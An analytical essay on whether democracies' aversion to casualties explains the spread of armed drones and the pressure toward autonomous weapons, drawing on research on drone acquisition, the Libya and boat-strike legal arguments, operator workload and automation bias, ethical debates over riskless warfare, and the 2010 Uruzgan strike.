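Sauer and Schörnig proposed in 2012 that drones appealed to democracies because they seemed to satisfy several democratic wishes at once. A government can avoid the casualty trap by transferring the risk in three ways. It can hire private military companies, whose dead attract less public attention. It can bomb from the air and let local allies fight on the ground. Or it can replace soldiers with technology, which Sauer and Schörnig considered the preferred solution after the other two had produced mixed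 results.

Cruise missiles had already spared American lives in 1998, but Sauer and Schörnig argued that their large warheads conflict with another democratic commitment, to the laws of war and the lives of civilians. A drone can watch for hours, wait until bystanders leave, and use a small missile. Drones were also thought to cost less to build and operate. They therefore seemed to protect both soldiers and civilians while saving money, which made them look like the "silver bullet" of the article's title.

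Sauer and Schörnig expected drones to backfire on the countries that developed them first. Much of a drone is civilian technology, so those countries would pay for the research and their rivals would copy the results. China had based its first few designs on foreign models, and by 2010 it could display around 25 designs at arms shows. Enemies who could not reach the pilots might attack civilians in the pilots' home countries. Governments would also fight more often, because with fewer soldiers at risk they would support missions they would otherwise have refused. Sauer and Schörnig also worried about the moral basis of killing without exposure to danger. They asked, for example, whether an off-duty drone pilot driving home in civilian clothes would be a legitimate target.

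The first half of this account explains why drones were appealing and has the advantage of not relying on casualties alone. The second half predicts that other countries would copy the technology, which they did, and that democracies would fight wars they would otherwise have avoided. That last prediction is much harder to confirm, because nobody can observe what the same government would have decided without drones.

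To support the claim that democracies led the way, Sauer and Schörnig looked up the Polity IV scores of the 34 countries that a 2011 military yearbook listed as owning medium or heavy drones. Polity IV scores governments from −10 (strongly autocratic) to 10 (strongly democratic). Of the 34 countries, 24 (71 percent) scored 6 or higher.

That figure needs to be compared with democracies' share of all countries, which was by then more than half. Democracies were also richer on average. Sauer and Schörnig acknowledged this but answered that even rich states have to choose. In 2004 the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, in favour of slower drones that any radar could detect. That is a fair reply to the idea that armies always buy the most advanced machine they can afford, but it doesn't show that concern about casualties decided the choice. The list of 34 also included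 countries whose drones carried no weapons.

### Who actually acquires them?

Fuhrmann and Horowitz assembled the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones for *Droning On* (2017). They found that both democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones of some kind, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones.

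Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tracked which countries pursued and obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019. They found that regime type made no significant difference up to 2010, just before Sauer and Schörnig made their count. From 2011 on, non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain armed drones. The researchers attribute this to China, which had begun exporting them and so removed an obstacle that had held back non-democracies in particular. Countries seeking status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, and that motive is unrelated to avoiding casualties.

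These results remove most of the support that the count of 24 out of 34 seemed to give. If autocracies buy armed drones as eagerly as democracies once they can get them, a government can want them without a democratic fear of casualties. That fear could still be why democracies want them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that the two kinds of government have different incentives, and purchase data can't show buyers' motives.

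### What the buyers were thinking

Schneider and MacDonald investigated whether casualty aversion built the US drone fleets. Their question came from a visit to a Marine base about a decade before their 2025 book. Marines there explained why they distrusted remotely operated aircraft when enemy troops were close to their own, but one then remarked that, like it or not, "unmanned is inevitable". Schneider and MacDonald thought that people had made it inevitable, so they examined documents and interviewed former Pentagon leaders to find out how.

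They concluded that two beliefs were mainly responsible. One was that technology changes war in sudden leaps and that whoever leaps first gains an advantage. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, was its leading promoter. In the 1980s the office translated Soviet research on automation, and Marshall cultivated junior officers and officials who later rose to senior positions. The other belief was that machines could free leaders from a political constraint because, in a sentence quoted by Robert Coventry in Studies in Intelligence (2026), "the U.S. public is casualty intolerant". This belief took hold after Vietnam, especially among officers who had watched public support fall as losses mounted.

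The two beliefs favoured different weapons. Marshall's followers wanted sensors and long-range missiles for a war against a major power. People concerned with force protection wanted to keep troops out of danger in the wars the country was fighting, and after September 11 they had more influence. Each weapon also needed champions who could get it through Congress, and it had to suit the culture of a military service. That culture was often an obstacle. Air Force pilots at first avoided flying Predators because they feared it would hurt their careers. Yet the Air Force ended up with most of the drone missions, which Schneider and MacDonald attribute to its insecurity as an independent service.

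Reviewers admired the research but doubted parts of the explanation. Wes Hutto, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, found the causal process ambiguous. The champions succeed only when a war happens to suit their technology, so the wars, rather than the champions, may explain which technologies were adopted. Carl Rhodes, writing for the Australian Army's research centre, thought the book gave too little weight to what commanders needed. The Predator was not the most advanced system available, but it could keep up surveillance for longer than crewed aircraft could. Coventry objected that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the use of the Predator. The omission matters because the agency had no fighter pilots whose status a drone could threaten. If it wanted drones for the same reasons as the Air Force, service culture would explain less than Schneider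 and MacDonald suppose.

Hardly anyone in Washington will argue against protecting soldiers, so people may offer it as a reason for a weapon they want on other grounds. The Army did so for the Crusader, a gun with a crew. Schneider and MacDonald use documents and interviews to establish that the belief was widespread, but such evidence is less able to show how many drones the Pentagon would have bought without that belief.

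*Changing the Calculus of War* (Bennett, 2024), a doctoral thesis at University College Dublin, tested whether casualty aversion, economic gain or strategic advantage motivated Britain, Israel and Australia to develop and use remote and autonomous systems. Bennett looked outside the United States, arguing that its huge budget, frequent wars and influence over its allies make it a poor model for other democracies. Using official documents and a survey of political and military elites, the thesis found support for casualty aversion as a motive in Britain and Israel, while strategic advantage probably influenced Australian elites more.

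Israel's elites seem to have wanted machines partly to avoid casualties, even though the country faces enemies close to home and people are supposed to tolerate losses better in a war for survival. Australia shows that a democracy can want the same machines for a different reason. The thesis covers only three countries, and officials answering a survey may be readier to mention soldiers' lives than contracts for local industry. Still, it comes closer than the global datasets to testing motive, and it suggests that casualty aversion mattered more in some countries than in others.

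Most likely, American commanders kept asking for the Predator because of its endurance, and casualty aversion made it easier for politicians to approve their requests. Casualty aversion probably mattered more in the decision to use drones in places where the United States was unwilling to send people.

### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

Sauer and Schörnig feared that safer wars would be easier to fight, and they illustrated this with the Obama administration's defence of its 2011 Libya campaign. The campaign began in March with crewed aircraft, and on 21 March American forces had to rescue the crew of one of them. NATO took over command in early April. From 23 April American drones struck what the White House (2011), in a letter to Congress, called "a limited set of clearly defined targets". By the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, the United States was mostly refuelling other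 countries' planes and supplying intelligence, and some of the strikes it still carried out put no pilot at risk.

The administration set out its argument about hostilities in a report sent to Congress with the letter on 15 June. The report, as quoted in the Inquirer's *White House defends legality of Libya 'military action'*, said the operation involved no ground troops, no serious threat of American casualties, no sustained fighting or exchanges of fire, and no significant chance of escalation. On the same day, a group of House members from both parties sued to stop the operation, The Washington Times (2011) reported.

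The argument did not depend on drones alone, since high-flying bombers against a weak air force might have met most of its conditions. But it made the safety of American troops a reason for leaving Congress out, and drones are the easiest way to guarantee that safety. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone bought the Predator with the War Powers Resolution in mind, but once the fleet existed, it was also useful for leaving Congress out.

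The Trump administration used the same reasoning in 2025 for its attacks on boats that it accused of smuggling drugs. An official quoted in the Daily Herald said the operation did not amount to hostilities because drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, pointed out that the administration was also describing the strikes as part of an armed conflict. Brian Finucane, a former legal adviser at the State Department, objected that on this reading a president would never have to ask Congress before attacking people who could not shoot back.

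## Why would a remotely operated weapon come to act alone?

Saving soldiers' lives is a good reason to replace an aircraft's crew with a remote operator, but a poor reason to then remove the operator. Writers on autonomous weapons often treat the two as one step. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the two crew members of an F-15E fighter lost over Iran in April 2026. It concludes that it makes sense for people to operate machines from a distance at first, and later only supervise them. The rescue supports only remote operation, because an operator at a distant station would not need rescuing.

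The move from remote operation to autonomy must have other causes. The usual candidates are jamming, delay, attacks on operators, a shortage of staff and competition in speed. We can test whether casualty aversion is behind one of them by asking whether an army whose leaders and voters do not mind losing soldiers would have the same problem.

### A link that an enemy can cut

A remotely operated drone sends video to its operator and receives commands back, usually by radio. An enemy can jam the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can also cut it off. When the link drops, the drone does whatever its designers set it up to do. It may crash, circle until the signal returns, fly home, or carry on with the attack.

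The earlier the link fails, the more autonomy a drone needs to carry on. If the operator has already marked a howitzer, terminal guidance is enough. If the link fails ten minutes earlier, before anyone has found the howitzer, the drone can attack only if its software finds a target by itself. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by the website QOSHE, reports that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes. Their success depends on how well they have programmed the software that takes over.

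DARPA has prepared for the same problem with larger aircraft. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and military operations, its CODE programme let one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft and ran some trials with communications off and no satellite navigation.

Jamming gives militaries a reason to let drones act alone even if they don't care about casualties, because they would still lose drones to it. Casualty aversion contributes indirectly. A pilot in a cockpit can still make decisions when the radio fails, but a pilot on the ground can control the weapon only through the link. Governments that removed the crew to save lives therefore helped create this weakness, although wanting to save lives doesn't determine how they should fix it.

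Underwater vehicles offer a rough check on this reasoning. Radio works badly under water, and TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, sees strong technical, operational and strategic reasons for making uncrewed underwater vehicles largely autonomous. If saving lives were the main reason for autonomy, we would expect the strongest case for it on land, where infantry take heavy losses.

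### Delay over long distances

Operators in the United States usually reach a drone on another continent by satellite. A signal sent up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres high, and back down travels at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. David Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, puts the actual one-way delay between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds. The delay applies both to the video the operator sees and to the commands the aircraft receives, so it totals between 0.5 and 2 seconds, not counting the time the operator needs to think.

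Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, measured how such delays affect pilots in a dogfight. Twenty-nine fighter pilots each flew 12 simulated duels with different delays in their controls. The study scored their positions from 1 (directly behind the enemy and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front of the enemy). In duels that began at high speed, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406. Thirtyacre expects that a drop this large would probably mean defeat if the aircraft were equal and the pilots equally skilled. The pilots often knew where they wanted to point the aircraft but rolled past that position, and with longer delays they also struggled to control their speed.

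Dogfights are about the worst case for a remote pilot, and Thirtyacre expects them to become rare. A two-second delay will not let a howitzer in an orchard escape. Delay mainly interferes with flying the aircraft, and software can help with that without choosing any targets. U.S. Air Forces Central explained that satellite delay was why Predator crews near the war zone handled take-off and landing by direct radio, while a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that Reaper crews have learned to do both without the local pilots. Such changes in how the aircraft is flown need not change who orders an attack.

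Casualty aversion contributes more to the pressure from signal delay than to the pressure from jamming. An operator on a nearby ship or aircraft could control the drone by direct radio with almost no delay, but would be in more danger. Militaries also keep crews at home bases because they are easier to house and rotate there. Satellites in lower orbits can shorten the delay without moving anyone closer to the enemy.

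### Operators as targets

Someone steering a small drone from a cellar a few kilometres behind the front is exposed to enemy attack, unlike a Predator operator in Nevada. A signal strong enough to reach the drone may also reach enemy receivers, which can be used to locate the transmitter. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes a Russian organisation of about 5,000 people whose combat detachments typically attack drone teams and supply lines. One Ukrainian brigade reportedly lost 70 percent of its drone operators to these attacks in a week, according to Euromaidan Press' *The most dangerous drone unit Russia has just lost its logistics base* (2026).

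Protecting one's own people can be a reason for more autonomy. If operators move back to escape attack, the signal has further to travel, and terrain or jamming is more likely to interrupt it. The drone then needs software that can do more by itself. Alternatively, a crew could launch a drone that needs no further commands and leave before the enemy finds the launch site. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that letting one person supervise several drones also improves survival, because it puts fewer operators near the front and gives the enemy fewer signals to trace.

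Autonomy would protect only some of the people who operate a drone. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical small strike drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that flies the drone replaces the pilot, but somebody still has to arm and launch it. There are also ways to protect pilots without replacing them. RUSI suggests moving control posts often and using relays, which let operators work further from the front.

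The motive can also be practical rather than political. One Ukrainian operator, quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), said that a drone is easy to replace but a pilot is not. A dictator with no voters to face would have the same reason to protect trained pilots. Ukraine is fighting a war of necessity, where casualty aversion should be weakest. The pressure to protect pilots is therefore better described as force protection, which casualty aversion can strengthen but does not have to cause.

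### Too many aircraft, too few people

The 2011 report's count of up to 170 people for each Predator or Reaper was probably about right. The Washington Times (2011) described a plan for up to 12,000 people to support 65 deployed aircraft, or about 185 each. RUSI says older drones need up to 150 to 200 people. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Air Force had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its own staffing targets.

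Reducing staff was an early argument for autonomy. PRIF, the Frankfurt peace research institute, made this argument when it presented a 2010 report by Niklas Schörnig, saying that increasingly autonomous drones would no longer need people to control them. But only a few of the 170 people involved decide whether to attack. The others launch and repair the aircraft or handle the pictures it collects, so software that sorts video could save far more work than software that approves strikes.

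The people at the controls make up a larger share of the crew for a small drone than for a large one. Russia has met the need for operators by adding people. Since early 2025, a standard detachment of the Rubicon organisation has grown from 149 posts to 474, and most of its quadcopter teams still have three members. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Rubicon lowered its recruitment standards to grow and took drone teams from regular units. An army can therefore keep people in control of more drones, at least for a time, but those people may be less skilled.

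An army indifferent to losses would need trained operators too, and it might run out of them sooner.

### Twenty drones and one operator

Suppose that each drone finds something to attack three times an hour and that an operator needs four minutes to review each case properly. One drone then takes up 12 minutes of the operator's hour:

drones per operator = 60 ÷ (3 × 4) = 5

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026), a paper about a display for controlling drone fleets, explains that they estimate it from how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction with it takes. In this example, each drone needs four minutes of attention every 20 minutes, so the fan-out is again five.

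Twenty drones raise 60 decisions an hour, so a single operator has one minute for each. The force can respond in three ways, or combine them:

- It can add staff. Four operators with five drones each can give every decision its four minutes.
- It can shorten the review to one minute, a quarter of the time a proper review takes.
- It can let the weapons decide. The operator properly reviews 15 decisions an hour and the software makes the other 45.

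Adding a few operators can preserve proper human review of every attack. If each drone previously had its own pilot, the force needed 20 pilots. If it automates only the flying, four operators can run the drones and still review every attack properly. Going from four operators to one saves only three more people but removes three quarters of the review time. A shortage of pilots is therefore a strong argument for software that flies drones, but a much weaker one for software that chooses targets.

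In practice, even five drones would be too many. The operator would be busy every minute of the hour, and decisions do not arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = 4 × b ÷ (2 × (1 − b)) minutes

where b is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With three drones, b is 0.6 and the average wait is three minutes. With four drones, b is 0.8 and the wait rises to eight minutes. With five, the queue keeps getting longer. By the time the operator looks at a target, it may have driven away, so there is pressure to hurry long before the fleet reaches 20.

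The number of drones also matters less than the number of separate targets. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that in a January 2026 test in Florida by the drone software company Auterion, one operator assigned three drones to three targets and authorised the attacks, which required only three decisions. DroneXL (2026) reports that the Chinese military has shown one person controlling 200 drones. If each of those drones needed three decisions an hour, the operator would have six seconds per decision. But if all 200 flew at the same target, one four-minute review could cover them all.

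### What happens to the quality of review?

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied field exercises at US Army urban training sites in which one person managed 100 robots. According to *GURU*, however, that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in the number of drones affect people watching them. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight or more. A military operator might face such a jump after taking over the drones of a colleague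 who has lost contact.

The task was far simpler than deciding on an attack, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring. They also conclude from earlier research that there is no universal limit on how many drones one person can manage, because the limit depends on the task, the display and how the drones behave. The figure of five in the example is therefore only as reliable as the assumed four minutes.

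A hurried reviewer may also rely too much on the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this on medical experts who used AI to help estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert changed a judgment about whether the figure was above or below 25 percent because the AI's estimate fell on the other side. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, while 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, but it made them more serious. The sample was too small for firm statistical tests, and findings about pathologists may not apply to drone operators, but the result suggests that counting how often people overrule the machine could miss some of the harm caused by haste.

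Soldiers may be less likely than other people to trust software too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this, though they can't prove it. A survey that took a median of 12 minutes also cannot reproduce the strain of making 60 life-or-death decisions an hour. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied, so better software could make its supervisors less alert.

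Shorter reviews let one operator cover many more drones. At 20 seconds per target, the pace that early reports gave for Israeli operators in Gaza, one operator in the example could cover 60. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds are probably wrong. They say Israel's use of Lavender, the system in those reports, reflected the level of confidence that its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

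### "Autonomy begets autonomy"

Sauer and Schörnig's argument from speed applies even where there is no shortage of people. If one side automates part of its attack, it fires sooner. Its opponent then loses fights while waiting for a person to approve each shot, so it automates too. Now neither side has an advantage, and each can regain one only by removing another human step. The Foreign Affairs essay made much the same prediction in 2026: "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". A dictatorship would face this pressure as much as a democracy.

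The argument works only if human approval delays the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes nine minutes to reach an orchard 15 kilometres away, so an operator can spend four of those minutes reviewing the target without delaying the strike. Defence against incoming missiles leaves no spare time for review, and a dogfight leaves very little.

Armies can also save time on the work that leads up to a decision. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. The commanders still made the decisions. But once everything else takes minutes, careful human review looks like the next step to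 speed up, and Sauer and Schörnig expected the process to continue this way.

So far the process has not gone as far as they feared. In 2012 they thought the incentive to buy autonomous weapons would be "overwhelming". According to the Foreign Affairs essay, drones that can find and strike targets without an operator's continuous control now number in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones. CSIS writes that, despite the marketing, nobody has fielded a drone that can complete a whole mission by itself, although it considers Russia's V2U close. This shows that remote control can remain in wide use through more than a decade of competition, though the prediction could still prove correct because the software is improving quickly.

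### Which pressures come from casualty aversion?

| Pressure | What software takes over | Does it follow from casualty aversion? | How a person can keep deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Steering to a chosen target, or finding one if the link fails early | No, except that removing the crew made the link essential | Control by cable, or calling off the attack when the link fails |
| Delay | Mostly flying, including take-off and landing | Partly: operators stay far away for safety, but also for convenience | Automatic flight, or satellites in lower orbits |
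| Attacks on operators | Tasks that keep operators near the front or on the radio | Partly: it strengthens the pressure, but the need to keep skilled people is enough to cause it | Relays and frequent moves |
| Shortage of staff | Flying and watching video, then reviewing targets | No | More reviewers, or fewer targets for each |
| Competition in speed | Approval of the attack | No | Review while the weapon is on its way |

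Casualty aversion helped lead militaries to operate weapons remotely by radio, but whether those weapons then became autonomous depended mostly on the enemy's ability to attack that link and the operators. The United States, a democracy fighting wars of choice, kept people in charge of its Predator and Reaper strikes. If casualty aversion led directly from remote operation to autonomy, such a country should have automated first. The pressure to automate now looks strongest in Ukraine, where both sides accept heavy losses and operators are within the enemy's reach.

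### Remote control can last

The Predators and Reapers show how long people can stay in control when conditions are favourable. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) counted at least 1,588 missiles and bombs released in 42,986 US Air Force missions before 2014, fewer than four per hundred missions. From 2014 to the end of 2016, the aircraft released 6,217 weapons in 35,653 missions, or about 17 per hundred. Crews still operated the aircraft remotely even though the rate had risen more than fourfold.

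That record comes from wars in which the crews usually had plenty of time. Even at the higher rate, crews fired nothing on a typical mission. If each mission had lasted ten hours, the aircraft would have released one weapon about every 57 hours of flight. Crews also reviewed many targets that they did not attack, so they made more decisions than these figures suggest, but surely far fewer than three an hour for each drone. Their enemies mostly could not jam the satellite links. The record therefore shows that remote operation does not lead to autonomy by itself, but not how well it would work against a better-equipped enemy.

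Fibre-optic control is an answer to that kind of enemy. The drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the video and the commands. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, and the enemy has no control signal to trace. A person can watch the target until impact, which radio control often no longer allows. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces regularly attack Ukrainian supply routes with such drones, some of which wait on the ground until a target approaches. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Every drone also still needs its own operator, so the cable does not ease the shortage of staff.

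A force can also reduce the number of decisions. In the example, it might send its 20 drones only to places where scouts have already found the enemy. If each drone then required three decisions every four hours instead of three every hour, one operator could fully review every decision. The force would miss some targets elsewhere, which may be acceptable when it is attacking a known gun position but not when it is trying to stop a breakthrough.

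If commanders let software choose targets, they can still limit where, when and what it attacks. The Foreign Affairs essay suggests letting autonomous weapons strike armoured vehicles inside a defined corridor, but requiring a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The person can only do this while the link to the weapon works. If an enemy jams the link when a tank is parked beside a hospital, the drone has to hold its fire, so the commander has to accept beforehand that the tank may get away.

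## Can removing soldiers from danger give humans more time to decide?

A soldier under threat may have to shoot before being sure of the target, because waiting could be fatal. A drone's crew does not face that danger, so it can keep watching, ask for advice and hold its fire when in doubt. If crews behave this way, casualty aversion improves human judgment, which is the opposite of the effect described in the fourth link of the argument.

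### The case for a crew that can wait

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards worried about civilians, so he shouted a warning first, which gave any Germans below the chance to come out shooting. Walzer thought Richards did the right thing. A machine at the cellar door could shout the same warning without putting anyone's life at risk.

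The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in a 2010 paper, "Moral Predators", that commanders have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. His argument rests on a principle of unnecessary risk. Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal danger, unless the danger helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The commander must therefore send a drone if it can do a justified mission as well as a crewed aircraft. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser calling drones "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving warriors further from their enemies.

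The duty applies only if the drone does not make it harder to spare civilians. NATO's pilots over Kosovo flew high to stay safe, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that more civilians died as a result. Strawser thought drones could avoid that trade-off. According to a summary of the paper on the blog The Other Side of History, a pilot in no danger is less tempted to break the rules and can evaluate the target before firing. Strawser also rejected weapons with no human in or on the loop, so the duty does not extend to fully autonomous weapons.

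Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that a robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so its designers could make it hold fire whenever the target is uncertain, even if the enemy then destroys the robot. He expected robots to follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do, though not perfectly.

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, gives a more practical version of this case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that the endurance of uncrewed aircraft leaves "all the time necessary to be sure" before an attack. He also quotes a list from UN talks in Geneva of ways autonomy could protect civilians, including by reducing the need for "immediate fires in self-defense".

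A rule of thumb captures the reasoning that these arguments share. Let p be the probability that the people in view are hostile, h the harm they would do if they are hostile and the crew waits, and c the harm of killing them if they are innocent. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if

p > c ÷ (c + h)

If c and h are both 10, the crew should fire once it is more than 50 percent sure. If the crew is out of danger and h falls to 1, it should wait until it is about 91 percent sure. No army fights by this formula, but it shows that the argument assumes nobody else is in danger. If the people in view seem to threaten a patrol on the ground, h might rise to 30, and the threshold would drop to 25 percent even though the crew is safe.

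There is good evidence that danger leads to mistakes. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, reports that mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, often because troops thought they faced a threat. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and one of the people appeared to be carrying a weapon. The people were cutting grass for their animals with sickles, but the soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four other young people.

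In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that fear, bias and exhaustion distort soldiers' decisions so badly that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people. But some of these problems do not depend on danger. People who have already made up their minds can misread evidence even when they are safe.

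A safe crew may not keep its extra time either. Deptula says the United States is counting on making decisions faster than any adversary, and praises autonomy for shortening every step from finding a target to attacking it. Deptula thinks this speed would save lives by ending wars sooner. But a commander can use the extra time either to check the target or to attack earlier, and an operator who has to cover many drones may have no time to spare.

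### If the crew is safe, why may it kill?

Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale, raised a different problem in 2002, when armed drones were still new. In war, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong as individuals, but Kahn thought this permission depended on both sides running a risk. In a passage reproduced in Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), he writes that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

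Kahn argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* that if only one side is in danger, warfare has to become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions. Police officers may shoot someone who poses an immediate threat, but otherwise they are supposed to make an arrest, and they are not allowed to accept the deaths of bystanders as readily as armies do. If Kahn is right, a safe crew has a duty to use its extra time, because it can't excuse haste by saying it feared for its life.

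In *Rights, Wrongs and Drones*, a 2013 article for the Royal Air Force's journal, Peter Lee rejects the idea that combatants must run equal risks. Artillery crews have long shelled enemies armed only with rifles, and warships fire at targets that cannot fire back. Lee thinks the right to kill comes mainly from a state's right to defend itself and includes killing to protect other soldiers. In his view, a Reaper drone crew thousands of miles away may fire to save an army patrol, just as a gun battery several miles away may.

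Neil Renic's book *Asymmetric Killing* (2020) argues that the extreme inequality of risk in a war fought only with drones undermines the moral case for fighting. The Strategy Bridge's review, *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing*, objects that Renic treats unequal risk as if it were wrong in itself.

Lee's reply is a persuasive defence of the right to fire, but it assumes that soldiers still face the danger the drone was supposed to remove. A crew that fires to protect a patrol has to consider what will happen to the patrol if the crew waits.

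### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. They had intelligence that the Taliban were gathering to attack them, and aircraft had spotted vehicles driving toward them. American forces tracked the convoy for more than four hours, according to *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011). The watchers included a Predator crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida and a gunship crew, but the gunship left at 5:34 a.m. because it was low on fuel.

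The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the night in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, using interviews and transcripts from the official investigation led by Major General Timothy McHale. At 5:36 the analysts in Florida reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The Predator's camera operator didn't believe them, and the pilot told the ground team about two "possible" children. When the crew saw no weapons on some of the travellers, it suspected they were hiding weapons. When the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, the camera operator took that as another sign that they were Taliban.

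Behaviour helps to distinguish fighters from families only if one group is more likely to show it. Any devout Muslim might stop to pray at dawn. The crew treated such ordinary behaviour as evidence of hostility, so watching for longer made them more confident but no better informed.

Shortly before seven, after two American jets flew over, the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The analysts in Florida wrote that the convoy was too far from the troops to be outflanking them, but the Predator crew never passed this assessment on. The pilot later told investigators that treating the turn as a possible flanking move was the "most conservative call", because it meant "keeping our guys on the ground safe". One investigator, a former brigade commander, had assumed that "conservative" meant not firing.

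Those involved also disagreed about how soon the convoy could reach the troops. Shortly after eight, staff at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar measured the straight-line distance as 12.8 kilometres. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. To do that, they would have had to average 38 to 51 kilometres an hour in a straight line, over country where they had rarely exceeded 16. An officer in Kandahar estimated 35 to 45 minutes, and two of the helicopter pilots estimated at least two or three hours. The convoy had been about 5.5 kilometres away when the Americans first saw it, so the distance had more than doubled while the fear of attack grew.

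The headquarters in Kandahar was calmer, and its commander later said, "we felt like we had time". Its lawyer saw no hostile act or intent in the video and recommended a show of force. The staff decided to send helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The ground commander did not know about this plan. He had heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack, and he believed the Taliban were surrounding him. He cleared two other helicopters, already on call, to attack the convoy.

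The helicopters' crews fired missiles and rockets, then stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested they were women. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the wounded included a woman and three children. The investigation credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for waiting several hours. It also found that the drone personnel had ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force.

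Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues that so much observation did so little good because the personnel had already decided that they wanted a strike and spent their time satisfying the conditions for a legal one. They looked for weapons, classed the passengers as men of fighting age, and described the driving as a tactical manoeuvre. The analysts in Florida and the lawyer in Kandahar both had doubts, so Holder goes too far in writing that the possibility that the travellers were not insurgents "was never entertained". However, those doubts did not reach the ground commander before he authorised the attack.

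There were other problems besides fear for the troops. One analyst told McHale that the Predator crew's "desire to engage targets" interfered with its assessments. In Kandahar, a captain with three weeks in the job oversaw the night shift while more senior officers slept. Still, the feared attack on Khod gave everyone a reason to treat the convoy as urgent, and the ground commander cited it as the reason for the strike.

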